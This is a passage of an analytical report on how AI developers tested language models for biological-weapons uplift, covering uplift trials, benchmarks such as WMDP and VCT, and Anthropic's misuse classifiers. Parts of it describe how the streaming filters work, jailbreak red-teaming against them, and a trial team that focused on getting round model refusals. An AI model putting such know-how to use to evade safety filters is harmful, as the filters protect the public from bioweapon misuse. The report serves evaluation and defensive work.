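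The p-value was 0.64. If the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in about 64% of such experiments. The trial therefore gave no reason to believe that the models helped or hindered, but it could not rule out a modest effect. Each team produced one plan, so RAND had about 15 plans to compare rather than 45. The RAND researchers acknowledged that their method was sensitive to who was on each team and suggested using more models and participants in future.

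The two announcements are compatible, because a model might improve logistics without improving the overall score, especially if the science was too poor for the logistics to matter. DailyAI reported that no team produced a workable plan. That result shows that the task is hard for such teams, but it is weaker evidence about whether a model might help a more competent group that is closer to succeeding. AI CERTs notes that the highest score went to a specialist team, outside the main comparison, that concentrated on getting round the models' refusals. One team's result could be luck, but it suggests that skill with the models mattered.

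### OpenAI's trial with Gryphon

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) appeared on January 31, within a week of RAND's result. It reported the largest such study up to then, with 100 participants. Half were biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and half were students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned 25 people in each group to use only the internet, and gave the other 25 GPT-4 as well.

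Each participant worked alone for up to five hours on five research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Gryphon based the tasks on different agents so that nobody could combine the answers into a single plan. A Gryphon virologist, who did not know which participants had used the model, scored the answers from 1 to 10 for accuracy (whether they included all the key steps) and completeness (whether they included the practical details needed to carry out those steps). A second expert checked the scores.

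With GPT-4, the biologists' average accuracy rose by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Average completeness rose by 0.82 and 0.41 points, respectively. OpenAI found no clear effect on innovation, the time taken or how difficult people found the tasks. None of the differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons.

The biologists used a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the ordinary version. About 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal, compared with 1% of the biologists'. The trial therefore cannot show whether the biologists' larger gain came from their expertise, fewer refusals or both. It also cannot show how much the unrestricted model would help a beginner, which OpenAI needed to know for its "high" threshold.

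The result on time seems to conflict with OpenAI's claim in March 2023 that GPT-4 had shortened some research on weapons by several hours. The tasks in the trial took only 20 to 30 minutes each, so there was little time to save. Some of the gain in completeness may reflect what people recorded rather than what they had learned. OpenAI pointed out that language models write long answers, whereas people searching the web do not always note down every detail they find.

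### Why "not significant" did not mean "no uplift"

Whether a difference of 0.88 points counts as significant can depend on the test. With 25 people in each group and an assumed standard deviation of 1.5 points in the biologists' scores, the standard error of the difference between the group averages would be 1.5 × √(1/25 + 1/25), or about 0.42 points. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.03 to 1.73 points. If GPT-4 made no difference, a gain of 0.88 or more would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. That is below the conventional limit of 5%, so a researcher who had planned only this test would report a significant result.

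OpenAI, however, ran 50 tests, one for each combination of five measures, five tasks and two groups. With a 5% significance threshold, 50 tests would produce two or three false positives on average even if the model had no effect. The Bonferroni correction, which OpenAI used, reduces this risk by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. The threshold for 50 tests is 0.1%, so a result with a 2% probability of arising by chance no longer counts as significant.

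OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested nothing else. The headline result therefore depended heavily on how many comparisons OpenAI made at once. The footnote doesn't settle whether the difference should count as significant, because researchers who choose their test after seeing the data can nearly always find something significant.

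The stricter limit also makes real effects easy to miss. Under the same assumptions, if GPT-4 raised the biologists' accuracy by one point, a trial of this size would miss the effect about four times in five. The true gain would have to be about 1.7 points for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it. OpenAI said the trial could detect only very large effects. For the students, the interval would run from about −0.6 to 1.1 points, so their result is consistent with a small loss, no effect, or a gain larger than the one measured for the biologists.

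OpenAI itself described the effect as "at most a mild uplift" and concluded that unrestricted GPT-4 may help experts find information about biological threats. It also argued that ordinary statistical methods are badly suited to such tests because they are designed mainly to avoid false alarms, while a missed danger could do far more harm. Pannu and colleagues also gave some weight to the consistent improvement in experts' accuracy, and thought future models might offer a real advantage.

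Statistical tests could not establish how large a gain would be dangerous, so OpenAI chose a score of 8 out of 10 as a level of concern. More people reached that score with GPT-4 on almost every task, but the differences were again not statistically significant. Even a precisely measured gain of 0.88 points would not show whether more people could build a weapon. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no well-founded way to turn such scores into a risk level, although the policy it had published six weeks earlier depended on doing so.

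### Anthropic and Meta report less

Developers published less about later trials, which might otherwise have narrowed the uncertainty. According to *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Anthropic reported a "minor uplift" from Claude 3 in March 2024 but did not give the number of participants or say whether the result was significant. Gryphon was involved, as it had been in the RAND and OpenAI studies. All three therefore drew on one contractor's ideas about what an attacker needs to know, and any mistake in those ideas could have affected every result.

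Meta said in early 2024 that it ran "specific tests" of whether its models could help produce weapons, but published no method. That July, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) described a trial in which pairs of participants with little or moderate expertise had six hours to plan a fictitious chemical or biological attack. Some pairs used only the internet, and others also used Llama 3. Specialists scored the plans. Meta found no significant uplift and judged that releasing the model carried little additional risk. It said it had checked beforehand that the sample was large enough, but it did not publish the number of participants or the scores, so outsiders cannot calculate how large an effect the trial might have missed.

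That gap matters more for Meta than for the others, because it released Llama 3 with open weights and could not withdraw copies that people had already downloaded.

### The sceptical case

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* treats these studies as evidence that current models do not meaningfully increase the risk of an attack. A US government commission on biotechnology had reached a similar conclusion in January 2024, reasoning that language models offered no information that was not already online. The trials alone are not enough to support the paper's conclusion, because they were small and tested models that developers soon replaced. DailyAI quoted Mouton as saying that future models might close the knowledge gap.

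The sceptics had a better argument about the laboratory work and other physical stages of an attack, which none of these trials tested. The review cites one estimate that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access. If a lack of laboratory skill stops nearly everyone else, improving written instructions might hardly change the number of attacks.

OpenAI's trial gave this view some support. The company's staff were surprised by how much dangerous material participants found without AI, and noted that bioterrorism had nevertheless remained rare. They inferred that laboratory access and expertise were more likely to be the bottleneck. But this inference holds only if models cannot also supply some of that expertise, and Gryphon's red-teaming in 2023 had suggested that they could. None of the 2024 trials tested this in a laboratory, and the first results from experiments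 that did came in 2026.

Staff of Cohere and Mistral, two developers that had published nothing about their biological testing by March 2024, helped write the review. Both companies would save money and effort if the risk was small. SecureBio had a financial interest too, in selling evaluations, and neither interest refutes the arguments on either side. The review called for studies of the whole chain of events leading to an attack, with clear controls and realistic conditions, and for more attention to models built specifically for biology. It did not ask developers to stop testing.

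### The advice to concentrate on pandemics

Pannu and colleagues at Johns Hopkins agreed that the trials were inconclusive, but also thought the researchers had asked the wrong question. They found the question of whether a model helps with "bioweapons planning" too vague, and hard to apply to anything except a chatbot. They wanted evaluators to focus on abilities that could lead to a pandemic in people, or to similar outbreaks in animals or plants, whether caused deliberately or by accident.

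They gave two main reasons. A poison or noncontagious germ can kill many people, but the harm eventually ends, whereas a contagious germ can keep spreading after its release. And testing for every possible misuse would be endless, while restricting every hazardous topic would do too much harm to science and public health. In the later journal version, *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues conceded that this approach differs from ordinary biosafety practice, which gives more attention to common accidents than to rare disasters. They also advised against building tests around lists of named pathogens, since engineering can give an organism new traits that no list covers.

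Their proposal has a drawback that they discussed only briefly. A developer that tested only for pandemic risk might miss the first signs that its model was helping someone poison a building or spread a disease that isn't contagious. Such attacks are probably easier than starting a pandemic, so an attacker who can't do that may still be able to carry them out. The proposal therefore makes a stronger case for testing pandemic risk first than for testing it alone.

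The first policies of Anthropic and OpenAI predated this advice, and Google DeepMind's appeared at about the same time, so only later revisions could have followed it. Anthropic called biology its "first area of effort", but it defined catastrophe as thousands of deaths, far fewer than a severe pandemic causes. OpenAI came closest to the advice in its "critical" level, which mentioned easily transmitted agents that could kill millions. Pannu and colleagues said this wording began to move towards what they wanted. But OpenAI's sample tests used agents from the second tier of a US government list. Pannu and colleagues advised against using that kind of list, and the most dangerous agents are in its first tier.

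Anthropic issued new versions in October 2024 and in March and May 2025, none of which narrowed the focus to pandemics. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the first of these, still covered all four kinds of CBRN weapon but set a more specific threshold, which was whether a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use such weapons.

In April 2025 OpenAI removed nuclear and radiological threats from its main category, leaving biological and chemical ones, and reduced its four levels to two, "high" and "critical". The updated *Preparedness Framework* defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, which again covers far more than pandemics.

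Google DeepMind, by contrast, widened its original biosecurity category to cover all CBRN threats in February 2025. It revised its policy again that September, and the revised *Frontier Safety Framework* lists guidance from the UK government, METR and the Frontier Model Forum among its references. A commentary on the next version, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticized the company for still relying on its own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

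By the end of 2025, all three developers had the capability thresholds that the Johns Hopkins researchers recommended, but the companies had created these before the advice appeared. None had adopted the distinctive part of the advice, which was to prioritize pandemics over other mass-casualty weapons, though none is known to have publicly rejected it. The companies' broader categories had practical advantages, since one team could handle all the weapons and governments already grouped them the same way.

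### Seoul and the government institutes

In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to assess their models for severe risks, to set thresholds beyond which those risks would be intolerable without safeguards, and to publish their policies by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published detailed policies. The other thirteen therefore had the most left to do, including Cohere, Mistral and xAI, which as of March 2024 had disclosed nothing about biological testing.

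The Seoul commitments mostly confirmed what the three pioneers were already doing. OpenAI's *Paris Summit Update on Voluntary Commitments* (2025) repeated the company's December 2023 rule that a model could be developed further only if its risk after safeguards was "high" or lower. The commitments also let each company define its own thresholds and use outside evaluators "as appropriate", so a company could keep its promise without hiring a biosecurity organization or following one's advice on testing.

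Giving government testers access to models changed practice more directly. At the UK's Bletchley summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed that governments should be able to test new models before release. In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, later renamed CAISI, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The US institute and its British counterpart then jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and published the results in November and December. Both tests covered biological capabilities.

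For these models, testers outside the company chose some of the biological questions and did not depend on the developer for payment. This met part of the Johns Hopkins center's 2023 request. But the center had wanted such testing to be a condition of release, and the agreements gave neither institute the power to block a release. In their journal article, published after President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order, Pannu and colleagues noted that neither government had released standardized biosecurity evaluations.

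## 2024 to mid-2025: outside groups' question sets become the developers' standard tests

The British and American governments had not yet published a standard biosecurity test when developers began testing their models with question sets written by four outside organizations: the Center for AI Safety, a US research non-profit; FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for biology; Gryphon Scientific; and SecureBio. Developers' use of these tests is easier to trace than their use of most other advice, because they reported it. The companies still chose which questions to use, in what format, and how much of the results to publish.

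### WMDP and ProtocolQA

In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) released the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The Center for AI Safety led the project with Scale AI, SecureBio and several universities, and one of the many authors worked at xAI.

Publishing questions about the weapons themselves could have helped attackers, so experts wrote proxy questions about knowledge that someone would need beforehand or that closely resembles the dangerous knowledge. At least two experts from different organizations checked each question, and two more judged whether each biology question was too sensitive to release. They held back 122 biology questions. Two models scored about as well on these as on the public ones, which is some evidence that the public questions can stand in for more hazardous ones.

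Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25% on average. Li and colleagues considered a low score reassuring, because a model without the knowledge probably can't help an attacker. A high score is harder to interpret, since a model may know the facts but be unable to combine them into a working sequence of steps. WMDP was also meant to measure how well researchers could remove hazardous knowledge from a trained model.

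WMDP was poorly suited from the start to identifying models that deserved concern. Zephyr-7B, a small model that anyone could download, scored 65.5% on the biology questions in the original paper. Human experts score about 60%, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary that discloses a tie to the WMDP project. If that figure is right, a small model had already outscored experts when the test came out, so developers could not use the expert score to pick out the later models that were worrying.

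ProtocolQA tests something closer to laboratory work. It is part of LAB-Bench, a set of tests that FutureHouse designed to see whether AI could assist professional biologists. FutureHouse wrote the questions by introducing errors into published laboratory procedures. A question might describe a routine method of copying DNA with one step altered, say that it produced nothing, and ask which change would fix it.

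OpenAI used the multiple-choice version to test o1-preview, which it released in September 2024. A month later, an employee of the funder Open Philanthropy, writing in a personal capacity, pointed out in *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* that the final model had scored 81%. OpenAI had not compared this with the score of human experts with access to Google, which was about 79% in FutureHouse's own study.

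By December, OpenAI had turned 108 of the questions into short-answer ones. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) reported that 19 scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience took the new version. Their median score was 42%, and none of the models reached it. o1-preview had looked equal to experts on the earlier version, but within three months it looked worse than them on the new one. Removing the answer options probably accounts for much of the change, since it is easier to recognize a correct answer than to produce one. But different experts took the two versions, so the format may not explain all of it.

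### Gryphon's questions for OpenAI

Gryphon's question sets were private commissions. The long-form set covers the same five stages of creating a biological threat as OpenAI's January 2024 trial, and Gryphon helped write the questions and marking rubrics. OpenAI marked the answers automatically using a version of o1-preview without safety training, and compared the model's marks with those of a biosecurity expert.

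A second set uses multiple-choice questions to test tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. Some answers are meant to be obscure to anyone who doesn't know the researchers in the field, and others to anyone who hasn't tried the procedure. OpenAI added 50 open-ended questions based on problems that virologists and molecular biologists recruited by Gryphon had encountered in their careers.

OpenAI first published a score on the multiple-choice set in August 2024, for GPT-4o. OpenAI's *GPT-4o* reported that the model got 69% when OpenAI asked each question ten times and took the most common answer. It gave no expert score, so readers could not tell whether 69% was good. The o1 system card then reported that the median expert had scored 57% and the experts' consensus answers 80%. Every model that OpenAI tested scored above the median but no higher than the consensus.

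Few malicious novices could assemble a panel of specialists and take its consensus, so a model that outperforms most individual experts could be useful to them even if the panel would do better. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that nearly all the models it tested had beaten the 80th-percentile expert, who scored 63%, but again emphasized that none had reached the consensus. The AI Frontiers commentary objected to this kind of standard, warning that companies were setting it so high that a real virologist, who has the skills to cause great harm, might not meet it.

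OpenAI also asked 46 biology experts to compare models' long-form answers with some of the best answers from human experts who had internet access, and collected thousands of judgements. The version of o1 without safety training won 75% of the comparisons for accuracy and 80% for how easy the procedure would be to carry out in a laboratory. This is stronger evidence of useful advice than a multiple-choice score, although the judges did not try out the procedures.

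Gryphon's multiple-choice set has never been public, so models are unlikely to have seen the answers in training. But this also means that outsiders can't check whether the questions are sound, and OpenAI's competitors can't run them. OpenAI was still using Gryphon's sets a year after Deloitte bought the company.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio designed the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) to measure the kind of help that a virologist gets from an experienced colleague when an experiment goes wrong. *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes the test, which has 322 questions, 221 with an image and 101 with text only. Each question is about what went wrong in a laboratory scenario or what to do next.

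SecureBio recruited virologists, many of them at the American Society of Virology's annual meeting. Each had at least a year of graduate-level research experience, and the average was almost six years. Sixty-eight experts submitted more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited each question, and writers and reviewers did not know each other's identities. SecureBio then gave the questions to non-experts and discarded any they could answer by searching the web.

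SecureBio left general molecular biology out of VCT, along with a small amount of virology that it judged too hazardous. The test covers only standard methods that scientists use for beneficial research. SecureBio therefore says that VCT measures the quality of a model's advice, not how hazardous the model is. It reasons that a model able to troubleshoot harmless virology could do the same for dangerous work.

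SecureBio gave virologists questions in their declared areas of expertise and let them use the internet. They averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test. SecureBio also compared o3 with each virologist on the questions that person had answered, and o3 did better than 94% of the virologists. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6%, which put it in the 81st percentile of the virologists, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6%, in the 75th. AI Frontiers gives slightly different figures, with 57 contributing virologists and o3 in the 95th percentile.

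The scoring partly explains why virologists averaged only 22.1% on questions in their own specialisms. In the format that SecureBio recommends, a question lists several statements, and a test-taker has to select all the correct ones and none of the others. If every question had five statements, someone who judged each statement correctly 74% of the time would get about 22% of the questions right (0.74⁵ ≈ 0.22), and someone who did so 85% of the time would get about 44% right (0.85⁵ ≈ 0.44). On those assumptions, o3's accuracy on individual statements is only moderately higher than the virologists', although its overall score is twice their average.

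The answer key records what a few virologists agreed was the right solution. SecureBio thinks individual experts are worse than it expected at identifying the consensus, while models trained on a whole field's literature are surprisingly good at it. It also found a few questions on which AI models' answers consistently differed from the key. If some of those answers were right, the models' true ability is higher than their scores indicate.

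SecureBio's most important finding for developers was that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, had been the first model to beat the median virologist. SecureBio published the comparison in April 2025, so the public learned that a widely available model had reached this level about fourteen months after its release. The test came too late to warn developers about that model, and the 2024 disputes over uplift went on without this information.

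### Why OpenAI's figures look different

OpenAI's system card for o3 did not include the model's 43.8% score. In the o1 card of December 2024, OpenAI reported a score of 59% on 350 virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio, and in the o3 card of April 2025 it reported an average human score of 40% on a set of the same size. Comparing these figures directly with SecureBio's would misleadingly suggest that o1 was far better than o3 and that virologists scored nearly twice as high as SecureBio had found.

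The difference in scores comes largely from the format. OpenAI asked for a single correct answer, whereas SecureBio's baseline required test-takers to select every correct statement. A single answer is easier to guess, and the format doesn't penalize someone who recognizes the best answer but misjudges the rest. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) note that the single-answer version is also easier for models. Both 40% and 22.1% are valid, but each is meaningful only when compared with model scores in the same format.

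Neither company has explained the difference between 350 questions and 322. OpenAI may have received an earlier selection, since it was using its set at least four months before SecureBio published the test, and SecureBio had started with more than 500 submissions. Ho and Berg report that some developers, including Google DeepMind, used VCT's former name, VMQA.

Even GPT-4o scored above the human average on OpenAI's version of SecureBio's questions. OpenAI nonetheless concluded that o3 and the smaller o4-mini, released together, did not reach its "high" threshold, but warned that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known threats. It did not say what score on the questions would have changed its conclusion.

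### Who reported which test

Anthropic took up two of the same tests within months of OpenAI. Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) reported that, within a year, Claude had gone from scoring below expert virologists on VCT to scoring comfortably above them. On LAB-Bench, Anthropic's latest model was close to experts at understanding protocols, better than them at planning DNA-cloning experiments, and still worse at interpreting scientific figures. Two months later, Anthropic included a virology test with images and a selection from LAB-Bench in its system card for Claude Opus 4.

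| Developer and model | Reported | Outside question sets | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4o | August 2024 | Tacit-knowledge set | 69% | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, o1-preview | September 2024 | ProtocolQA and cloning questions from LAB-Bench; Gryphon's tacit-knowledge set | 81%, 39% and 69% | *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* |
| OpenAI, o1 | December 2024 | SecureBio's virology questions; short-answer ProtocolQA; Gryphon's sets | 59% in virology; below the median expert on ProtocolQA | OpenAI |
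| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | VCT; LAB-Bench | Above experts on VCT | Anthropic |
| OpenAI, o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | SecureBio's virology questions; short-answer ProtocolQA; Gryphon's sets | Above the human average in virology; below the expert consensus on ProtocolQA and tacit knowledge | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | VCT; part of LAB-Bench | Above experts on VCT | Ho and Berg |
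| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | By June 2025 | Three outside tests, including WMDP | Near the top of the scale on WMDP | Ho and Berg |
| Meta, Llama 4 | By June 2025 | None named | Said it had run tests, without details | Ho and Berg |
| xAI | By June 2025 | Four tests that it had considered | No results | Ho and Berg |
| Amazon | Not known | Not known | Not known | None |

OpenAI ran WMDP on o1 as well but did not publish the score. Mueller and Donoughe report that by the end of 2025, Meta and xAI had joined Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in citing SecureBio's tests, making five developers in all. But they count citations in risk policies as well as in model cards, and a company can name a test in a policy without publishing a result. Amazon is not on their list or among the eight developers that Ho and Berg reviewed.

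Several developers now used tests that biosecurity specialists had written, but this followed the 2023 advice only in part, because the Johns Hopkins center and the MIT group had also wanted outsiders to do some of the testing. A developer can run a question set itself, so it can use the specialists' knowledge without giving them access to the model.

### How the tests reached the companies

Developers obtained the tests in several ways, which affected what each test was good for. Li and colleagues published WMDP online, where any developer could use it without asking. But its questions could also end up in a model's training data, and a high score might then show only that the model had been trained on the answers. OpenAI raised this concern about ProtocolQA, which is also public, noting that online discussion of the test could have reached its models even after OpenAI changed the format.

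SecureBio licenses the same exam to several companies instead of publishing it, which limits leaks and gives SecureBio a regular income. According to Mueller and Donoughe, developers have also hired SecureBio to measure how well experts do on a test and check the quality of evaluations.

Grants from the Frontier Model Forum paid for some of SecureBio's research on AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, and for follow-up work on earlier pilot projects. The Forum's member companies could therefore help fund tests together before any of them used the results. Open Philanthropy funded LAB-Bench, so the developers that used it bore little of the cost of creating it.

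### What a pass or a fail can show

In September 2024, OpenAI judged that o1-preview posed a "medium" risk rather than a "high" one, saying that creating a biological threat takes hands-on laboratory skills that the model could not replace. OpenAI was still developing a laboratory evaluation with Los Alamos National Laboratory, so it supported its judgement with three multiple-choice exams: ProtocolQA, Gryphon's tacit-knowledge questions and the LAB-Bench questions on cloning.

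The Open Philanthropy employee said such an exam would support the claim only if it were clearly easier than coaching a novice through laboratory work and the model clearly failed it. ProtocolQA was fairly easy, but o1-preview did as well on it as the experts. OpenAI had published no expert scores for Gryphon's questions, so nobody outside the company could say whether the model's 69% was a failure. The model did fall short on the cloning questions, scoring 39% against 60% for experts and 20% for guessing. But those questions are so demanding that professionals need special software and up to an hour for each one, so a model could fail them and still be a great help to a beginner.

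The critic's suspicion about Gryphon's questions was justified. Expert scores that OpenAI published in December showed that o1-preview had beaten the median expert. OpenAI also moved ProtocolQA to a harder format and tested experts on it, as the critique implied it should, although there is no documented link between the critique and these changes.

Some results also suggested that a model's own score could understate how useful it was to people. In a trial for the GPT-4o system card, OpenAI randomly assigned experts and novices to answer biological-threat questions with the internet, with GPT-4o, or with a version of GPT-4o that would not refuse. The critic read OpenAI's charts as showing that novices scored 20–30% with the internet and 50–70% with GPT-4o's help. Yet a month later, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o alone scored around zero on what appeared to be the same kind of long-form question.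 OpenAI may have changed the questions or the marking. If it did not, people were getting far more out of the model than the automated test did.

Anthropic's results from March 2025 point the other way. The model that had comfortably outscored the virologists on VCT gave novices some help in planning how to acquire a weapon, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. Such planning is harder than answering well-posed questions because the planner has to notice which questions to ask partway through a long project.

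Two tests of the same skill can also give different results. In reply to the critique, the researcher who built BioLP-bench, another test of laboratory troubleshooting, noted that GPT-4o had scored 53% on ProtocolQA and 17% on BioLP-bench, while an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 48% and 7%. A company using only one of the tests would have judged the models almost equal or GPT-4o more than twice as good, depending on which test it used.

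### Epoch AI's review

Ho and Berg examined the biological evaluations of eight developers in June 2025, shortly after the release of Claude Opus 4. They found that automatically marked question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, half of OpenAI's, and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The three most common sets were VCT, parts of LAB-Bench, and WMDP.

They thought VCT was by far the most informative of the three because it tests practical knowledge that is hard to find in print. WMDP's questions often reminded them of a science quiz. They doubted that the errors in ProtocolQA resemble the ones people make in real laboratories, and pointed out that an attacker could look up the correct version of a published procedure.

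Most of the tests had also become too easy for the models. Ho and Berg found that on nearly every public biology exam they studied, AI systems had gone from scoring below experts in early 2023 to scoring well above them. Many scores were approaching the maximum, at which point a test is saturated and can no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. VCT was the exception. Anthropic had called it saturated because Claude had outscored the experts, but Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake, since the best score was still only 43.8%. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a public tracker, later listed a higher top score of 48%, by Claude Opus 4.5.

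Anthropic used the word differently from Ho and Berg. Once a model beats every expert on a test, the test can no longer be used to show that the model is below expert level, even if the model's score could still double. The test remains useful for comparing one model with the next. Anthropic needed the first use because it was trying to rule out a dangerous capability.

Their second complaint was secrecy. Most evaluations other than the public question sets came with so little detail that outsiders had to take the companies' word for the results. Developers can reasonably withhold questions that might help an attacker, but Ho and Berg found omissions that this could not explain. For example, Anthropic said that one of its uplift trials would indicate significant additional risk if people with the model scored five times as well as people with only the internet, whose baseline was 25%. That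 put the threshold at 125%, which nobody could have reached if the scale stopped at 100%. Anthropic had not said where the scale stopped, although publishing that would not have helped an attacker.

This criticism was possible partly because Anthropic had published a threshold. Ho and Berg found no clear threshold for any individual test at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. They also counted ten biological evaluations in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 and four in OpenAI's report on o3 and o4-mini. Some other developers had reported nothing about biological testing.

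The third gap was that none of the question sets tested manual skill or the ability to obtain equipment and premises without attracting attention, so even a perfect score would not settle the sceptics' objection. Ho and Berg thought the objection had some force but could be overstated. Expert virologists do not usually treat manual skill as much more important than the other obstacles, and many people already have access to laboratories. Ho and Berg concluded that settling the matter would require physical trials, and that even those might mislead. A trial in a fully equipped laboratory would remove an obstacle that real attackers face, while a short trial would leave out the months of practice that a determined attacker could put in.

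Ho and Berg still thought Anthropic's decision in May 2025 to apply its stronger ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 was largely justified. Anthropic had claimed only that it could no longer clearly rule out that the model was dangerous. It had been able to rule this out for earlier models because they scored poorly on easy tests. Claude Opus 4's good scores removed that reassurance without proving that the model was dangerous. The evidence was too weak to demonstrate either danger or safety, and Anthropic's policy put the burden on showing safety.

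### Did developers take up the cheapest advice?

A sceptic could say that developers adopted the advice that was cheapest and easiest to follow. A company can run an existing question set on every new model in-house, without bringing in outsiders or recruiting volunteers. WMDP cost more than $200,000 to develop, or about $50 a question, and the developers that used it did not have to pay for it. Independent testing and uplift trials cost more and can delay a release.

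Developers' behaviour fits this account, as several companies used question sets routinely but human uplift trials were less common. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), only one of seven developers, Anthropic, had reported such a trial for its latest model by that July. The trial was small, with eight to ten participants per group, who spent up to two days drafting a plan, and Deloitte marked the results. OpenAI and Meta had run trials on earlier models but reported none for their latest ones.

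Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, argue that existing question sets also miss much of what matters. Most test whether a model's answers are correct, not whether it is more helpful than a search engine. They don't distinguish between attackers of different ability, and they leave out the non-biological parts of an attack, such as avoiding detection. The team's alternative has 1,010 open-ended prompts. Fifteen specialists marked one model's answers, each rating roughly 200 to 400 responses. Few developers would repeat that for every release, which helps to explain why automatically marked tests prevailed.

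The best argument for question sets is that they allow comparison. Ho and Berg consider them the only kind of evaluation whose results are easy to compare numerically, over time and between companies. Red-teaming and uplift trials seldom allow that. Without VCT, nobody would have known that Gemini 1.5 Pro had outscored the median virologist in early 2024, or how much better o3 was a year later.

But the companies used and reported the shared question sets differently, which made their models hard to compare. OpenAI changed the format of ProtocolQA, asked SecureBio's questions in an easier form than SecureBio recommended, and kept Gryphon's questions private. Anthropic showed its March 2025 scores only in charts. Nobody could have ranked OpenAI's, Google's and Anthropic's models in virology from the companies' own reports. SecureBio made a ranking possible by running the full test on all of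 them in one format. This supports the case for independent testing, which the companies had been slower to accept than the question sets. SecureBio has since published its own assessment, for which it ran VCT on a model before the model's release.

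## May to December 2025: misuse classifiers and the first activated biological safeguards

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with filters that block help with biological weapons. OpenAI did much the same in July with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse websites, run code and work through long tasks. These were each company's first releases with the stronger biological safeguards described in its written policy. Anthropic had run some filters since 2023, the year NTI asked developers for technical safeguards, but had published no figures on how well they worked. In 2025, both companies described how their filters were designed and published some error rates.

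### Anthropic's classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic builds its filters. The company first writes a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what users may and may not get from the model. A language model without refusal training then produces requests and answers to fit the rules. Anthropic translates and rewords these examples, and disguises some, so the filter learns to recognize a forbidden request in many forms. The company also adds harmless material from outside contractors to reduce false alarms. For Claude Opus 4, the rules distinguished prohibited uses, clearly harmless uses, and uses that might be legitimate but could also help an attacker, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

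The finished system uses two classifiers. One checks the user's request and can block it before the model answers. The other checks the answer as the model produces it, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. After each token *t*, it estimates the probability *p*ₜ that the complete answer will be harmful. If *p*ₜ exceeds a fixed threshold, the system stops the answer.

In training, each example answer has a single label, harmful or harmless, and the classifier is penalized at every token for the gap between *p*ₜ and that label, so it learns to recognize harmful answers early. Early recognition is difficult because an explanation of how to make a vaccine and one of how to misuse a virus may open with the same paragraph. A lower threshold stops harmful answers sooner but also cuts off more harmless ones.

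Anthropic also runs slower, more accurate classifiers over stored conversations. They cannot stop an answer, but they can detect one that the live filter missed, and Anthropic can then retrain the filter or act against the account. The company expected to fix a newly discovered weakness within days to weeks. Acting against an account requires judging the user's intent, which can be hard even for a human reviewer. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it had blocked researchers over possible bioweapons work. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* pointed out that a legitimate scientist could ask many of the same questions. Anthropic's claims about such misuse "met some skepticism", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*.

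Anthropic concentrated on stopping universal jailbreaks rather than blocking every hazardous fact. A universal jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that reliably defeats its safeguards on most questions in a field. Sharma and colleagues argue that beginners cannot check a model's answers and need detailed, correct help with many separate steps, so an occasional leak would not help them much. The argument is weaker for a trained biologist, who might be missing only one step.

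### What the filters catch and what they cost

Anthropic invited 405 people to try to get a prototype to answer ten forbidden questions, and offered rewards of up to $15,000. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody got all ten answered in even half the detail an unprotected model would give. One apparent success exploited a fault in how Anthropic had connected the filter, not in the filter itself. But the prototype refused far too many harmless requests to be usable in a product.

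Anthropic then trained a version with fewer false refusals and tested it with automated attacks. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* summarizes a second generation, which the company described in January 2026. The table lists the published figures for both and for OpenAI's monitor.

| Filter | Hazardous material | Harmless material | Added computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first generation | Success rate of attacks fell from 86% to 4.4% | Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points | 23.7% |
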